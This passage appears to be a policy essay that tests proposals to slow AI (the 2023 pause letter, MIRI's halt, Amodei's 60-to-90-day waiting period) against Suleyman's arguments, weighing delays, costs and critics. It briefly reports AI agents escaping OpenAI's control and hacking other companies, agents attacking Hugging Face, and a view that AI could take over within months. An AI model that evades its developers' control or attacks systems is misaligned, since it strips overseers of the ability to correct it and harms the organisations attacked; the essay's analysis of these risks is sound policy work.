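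Chips also fail the test of separability. The same processor can train a model that designs vaccines or one that breaks into computers, so withholding it delays both. Licensing chips for particular uses would be more selective than banning their export, but officials would have to check how the licensed owners used them.

Mitcham and Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology, object to the comparison with Apollo. They borrow a distinction from the economist Richard Nelson, who asked why a country that could put a man on the moon could not lift people out of its ghettos. Reaching the moon was a hard engineering problem with a clear goal. Making AI safe across the world is more like ending poverty because people disagree about the goal and the problem changes as they work on it. Mitcham and Fuchs also doubt that any nation or international body could detect dangerous AI projects and stop them.

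They are probably right about AI safety as a whole, but parts of the programme look like engineering. A government can order better masks, pay for spare vaccine factories or require a company to screen DNA orders, and then check the results. The weakened bacteria that followed Asilomar were a safety technology of this kind. Inspectors could also detect the largest AI projects for as long as these need thousands of chips.

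In the Air University review of Suleyman and Bhaskar, Captain Brad Worley calls most, if not all, of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of their bureaucracy and cost. Worley adds that Suleyman admits this, and accepts the list as a starting point for discussion. One reply is that several steps are useful without the others. The United States imposed its chip controls before any treaty on AI existed, and a country that stockpiles masks is better protected whatever its neighbours do.

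Suleyman can't rely entirely on that reply, because his tenth step requires the measures to reinforce one another. Export controls without safety research would leave the world facing the same danger two years later, and the research might finish too late if nothing slows the technology. Worley's objection is therefore strongest against treaties and popular movements, which take longest to arrange, and weakest against masks, audits and DNA screening, which a single government could begin paying for or requiring within a year.

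## Proposals to slow AI, tested against the argument

Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and company heads have proposed ways of slowing AI that range from keeping each new model out of AI research for a few months to an international halt with no end date. None would stop technology in general, so Suleyman's argument against a standstill applies only partly to each.

### Five proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could check. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The organisers said they did not want "a pause on AI development in general". More than 30,000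 people signed, but no leading laboratory stopped. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), which draws on interviews with some of the earliest signatories, reports that many signatories had not expected any leading laboratory to stop. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI ask for far more. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for an international halt like the one in MIRI's draft treaty. Nobody could own more than about eight of the best 2024 AI chips without international monitoring. They hope, among other things, that during the halt people will find ways to make themselves more intelligent and then work out how to build AI safely. That would require biology to keep advancing. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), they and Duncan Sabien recount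 how AI agents began to escape OpenAI's control in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. The statement did not specify how governments would enforce the ban.

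*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) asks for less. In it, 1,171 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The frontier means the most capable models. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the employees wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

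Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called on the industry to slow down. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous models. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models.

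Amodei's essays don't support the claim, made in some press comment, that Anthropic called for a global pause in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from that month, opens with a complaint that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. In September he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November that he still thought a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Some commentators may have mistaken a request for the power to slow AI down for a request to stop it.

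| Proposal | Breadth | Duration | Degree | Premises with some force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months | Halt | Crises, slightly |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | All work towards superintelligence | No fixed end | Halt | Coercion, living standards, crises, existing dangers |
| October 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Until scientists and the public are satisfied | Ban | The same, with coercion depending on enforcement |
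| Employees' letter, 2026 | Automated AI development | None set | Tools only | None yet |
| Amodei, 2026 | The most powerful models | 60 to 90 days for each | Slower | Living standards and crises, slightly |

### Where the premises apply

An argument that a permanent halt to all technology would be disastrous doesn't show that a short halt to one technology would be.

The claim that stagnant societies collapse applies to none of the five proposals. Even under the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want, people would keep developing new drugs, batteries and crops.

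Living standards are a more serious concern if the halt is long, because a century-long ban would rule out much of the help that Jones hoped AI might give a shrinking population. Even under such a ban, people in his model would keep getting richer. A six-month pause would have very little effect by comparison, unless AI was about to make growth much faster.

The dangers the world already faces also matter mainly for open-ended bans, because pauses shorter than several decades added little to them in the earlier example of a risky transition. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the transition is almost certain to kill everyone, so even a halt of many centuries would be safer. Their disagreement with Suleyman is therefore mostly about how dangerous superintelligence is, and his remarks on stagnation don't settle that.

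The coercion needed to enforce a limit depends heavily on where governments set it. Many small companies could break a limit set at eight of the chips described earlier, which would cost about $200,000, but only a few large sites could break one set at 8,000. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. In 2026 the US government showed that it could briefly hold such companies back. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These were limits on who could use finished models, which are easier to check than limits on research, and no foreign government had to cooperate. Still, they are evidence that some restraints on AI do not require mass surveillance.

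### How much time a waiting period gains

Amodei's waiting period is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. He believes this has been speeding up the whole industry since about the summer of 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

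A 60-day wait for a new model delays progress by less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the previous one. Suppose, with invented figures, that each new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast. In 60 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 40 days with the new one, so they lose 20 days. Six such waits in succession would delay progress by 120 days in total.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar total with a detailed model from the AI Futures Project. They found that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days for each model. The wait would probably have to be longer,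 because in their results each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the one before. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, so his proposal could gain a year, but not with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic also put off training its next model from November to at least January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". It is substantial commercially, because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

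A six-week delay can still help safety work. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that the delay had helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The number of fixes doesn't show how serious the problems were, but a company can gain some safety from a delay that hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

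Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom's advice to pause late rests on a similar judgement. But governments could have used a pause in 2023 to start designing inspections and negotiating treaties, neither of which required a powerful model. The employees who wrote in July 2026 complained that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI down.

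### What a limited measure could cost

The most direct harm from slowing AI is delayed medicine. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If better AI would eventually prevent one in twenty of the world's 170,000 daily deaths, and slowing AI by 126 days delayed the medicine by as long, the result would be about 1.1 million more deaths.

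To save as many lives on average as it loses, the delay would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by about one in 7,500. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the figure would be one in 750. Anyone who thinks the danger is at least 1 per cent should find those reductions plausible, provided that people use the time well. If they don't, patients will die because of the delay without any reduction in the danger.

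A delay can also help a less careful rival. In *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei notes American companies have rarely been more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If only American companies waited, a 126-day delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, and a two-year delay would use up all of it. Safety suffers if the rival that catches up takes fewer precautions, or if the American companies then abandon theirs to keep up.

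One proposal is to reach an agreement with China to slow AI. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties. President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Amodei does credit the White House with arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't let either country check how fast the other is developing AI.

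Developers may rush when a pause ends. Suppose they stop training larger models for six months but keep improving their methods, so that the computation needed for a given result falls each year to a third of what it was. Their first run after the pause would be about 1.7 times as effective as one at the start, even on the same chips. After a two-year pause, it would be nine times as effective. Safety researchers would face a sudden jump instead of a series of smaller steps, and every company would make the jump at about the same time.

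Governments can reduce this problem by choosing carefully what to delay. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the AI safety writer annawang (2026) proposes letting companies keep training models but barring them from using each new one, except for safety tests, until a fixed period has passed. Companies could then build improvements in method into each new model instead of letting them pile up. Amodei's waiting period has the same advantage, which the 2023 letter's proposal lacked.

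Temporary rules also tend to last longer than planned, as when the 60-day pause in flu research went on for a year. The October 2025 statement is especially open to this risk, because scientists may never broadly agree that superintelligence is safe, and nobody has the job of deciding when they do. Amodei's waiting period could also be extended indefinitely. A law that expired unless legislators renewed it would at least force them to reconsider, although it might expire when the danger was greatest.

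A pause might become permanent even if no rule required it. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy, a contributor to LessWrong, argues that AI progress depends on enormous investment, which a pause would drive away and which would be hard to attract again. Others fear a rush instead. wolajacy sums up the case as "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

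Investors have shown little sign of panic over short delays. When Anthropic announced its delay and its 14-day wait, its shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and a halt of several years would test investors much more severely. But it is hard to see how a wait of two or three months would cause the feared permanent loss of investment, since companies can keep selling their existing models in the meantime.

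### Opponents of slowing down

The heads of several AI companies quickly backed Amodei's call. On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, dissented. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI and would probably sell fewer if development slowed.

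Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies bending rules to their own advantage, usually to keep out competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of the plan. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Sacks's charge is a reason for fewer rules, but Karpf wants rules written by people outside the industry.

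The waiting period is poorly suited to protecting a leading company, because it applies to models much stronger than existing ones and the leader would have to wait while its competitors caught up. Testing and inspection are more likely to favour established companies, which can afford lawyers and already know the evaluators. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on China, which would hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors. Legislators could ease some of the suspicion by choosing the evaluators themselves and paying them from public funds.

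Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has disagreed with Amodei over slowing AI, though he accepts some oversight. At the end of September he joined other technology executives at the White House for the signing of a voluntary accord on superintelligence. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports him as saying that companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and that the public needed to be confident the technology worked as intended.

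Six companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Audits may find dangers a company has missed, but the company gets no extra time to deal with them unless somebody can make it wait.

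### Critics who want a longer halt

Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Häggström, who had objected to Bostrom's argument for haste, compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. In September he understood Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50. After reading the second essay, Häggström (2026) revised that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Even if AI needed six more generations to become extremely dangerous, six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days, and less in practice because work continues during each wait.

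Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants it longer. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China will last, and that slowing down only at home therefore cannot be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

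Lifland's plan shows that fear of a rival can be a reason to pause as well as a reason not to. A country that pauses to negotiate can start again if the talks fail, having lost only part of its lead. But its government might misjudge the talks and wait too long, or the rival might use them to catch up.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, also wants a pause until security and methods of controlling AI are much better. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. If he is right, a four-month delay would be valuable but would leave very little time to solve the problem. A pause now would come too early for researchers to make the best use of it if takeover is a decade further away than he thinks. The critics and Amodei agree that extra time is worth having, but differ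 mostly over how much of it safety research needs.

### Suleyman's views since the book

Suleyman has never ruled out a pause. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, two months after *The Coming Wave* came out, he told reporters that people would have to consider one very seriously within about five years.

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman announced that Microsoft would work towards "humanist superintelligence". He meant very capable AI that serves people and stays within limits, preferably designed for particular problems such as medical diagnosis instead of acting freely on anything. He rejected the idea of a race to build general AI, and wrote that nobody yet had a reassuring answer to how to contain a superintelligence. The following month he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape its control. Microsoft itself would judge whether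 a system posed that risk.

Speaking to Herrera in September 2026, he asked for less than Amodei did in his essay. He wanted companies to share information about their models but did not propose a delay. His employer, Microsoft, went further. Parekh lists its chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who quickly agreed with Amodei.

Suleyman therefore accepts slowing AI in principle, as he did in the book, where he wrote of slowing the wave for a time and in some areas. He hasn't publicly committed to a particular delay, such as Amodei's 60 to 90 days, and he still objects to giving up the technology.

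Suleyman's humanist superintelligence also weakens one of his arguments. If AI designed for medicine can find most of the cures, governments could hold back more general and independent systems without losing those cures. The October 2025 statement might even allow such a tool, since its organisers were worried about AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. Suleyman could answer that specialised systems will depend on advances in general ones, as many have so far. In that case a long halt to general AI would eventually slow medicine too, but a wait of a few months would do much less harm than his warnings about standstill suggest.
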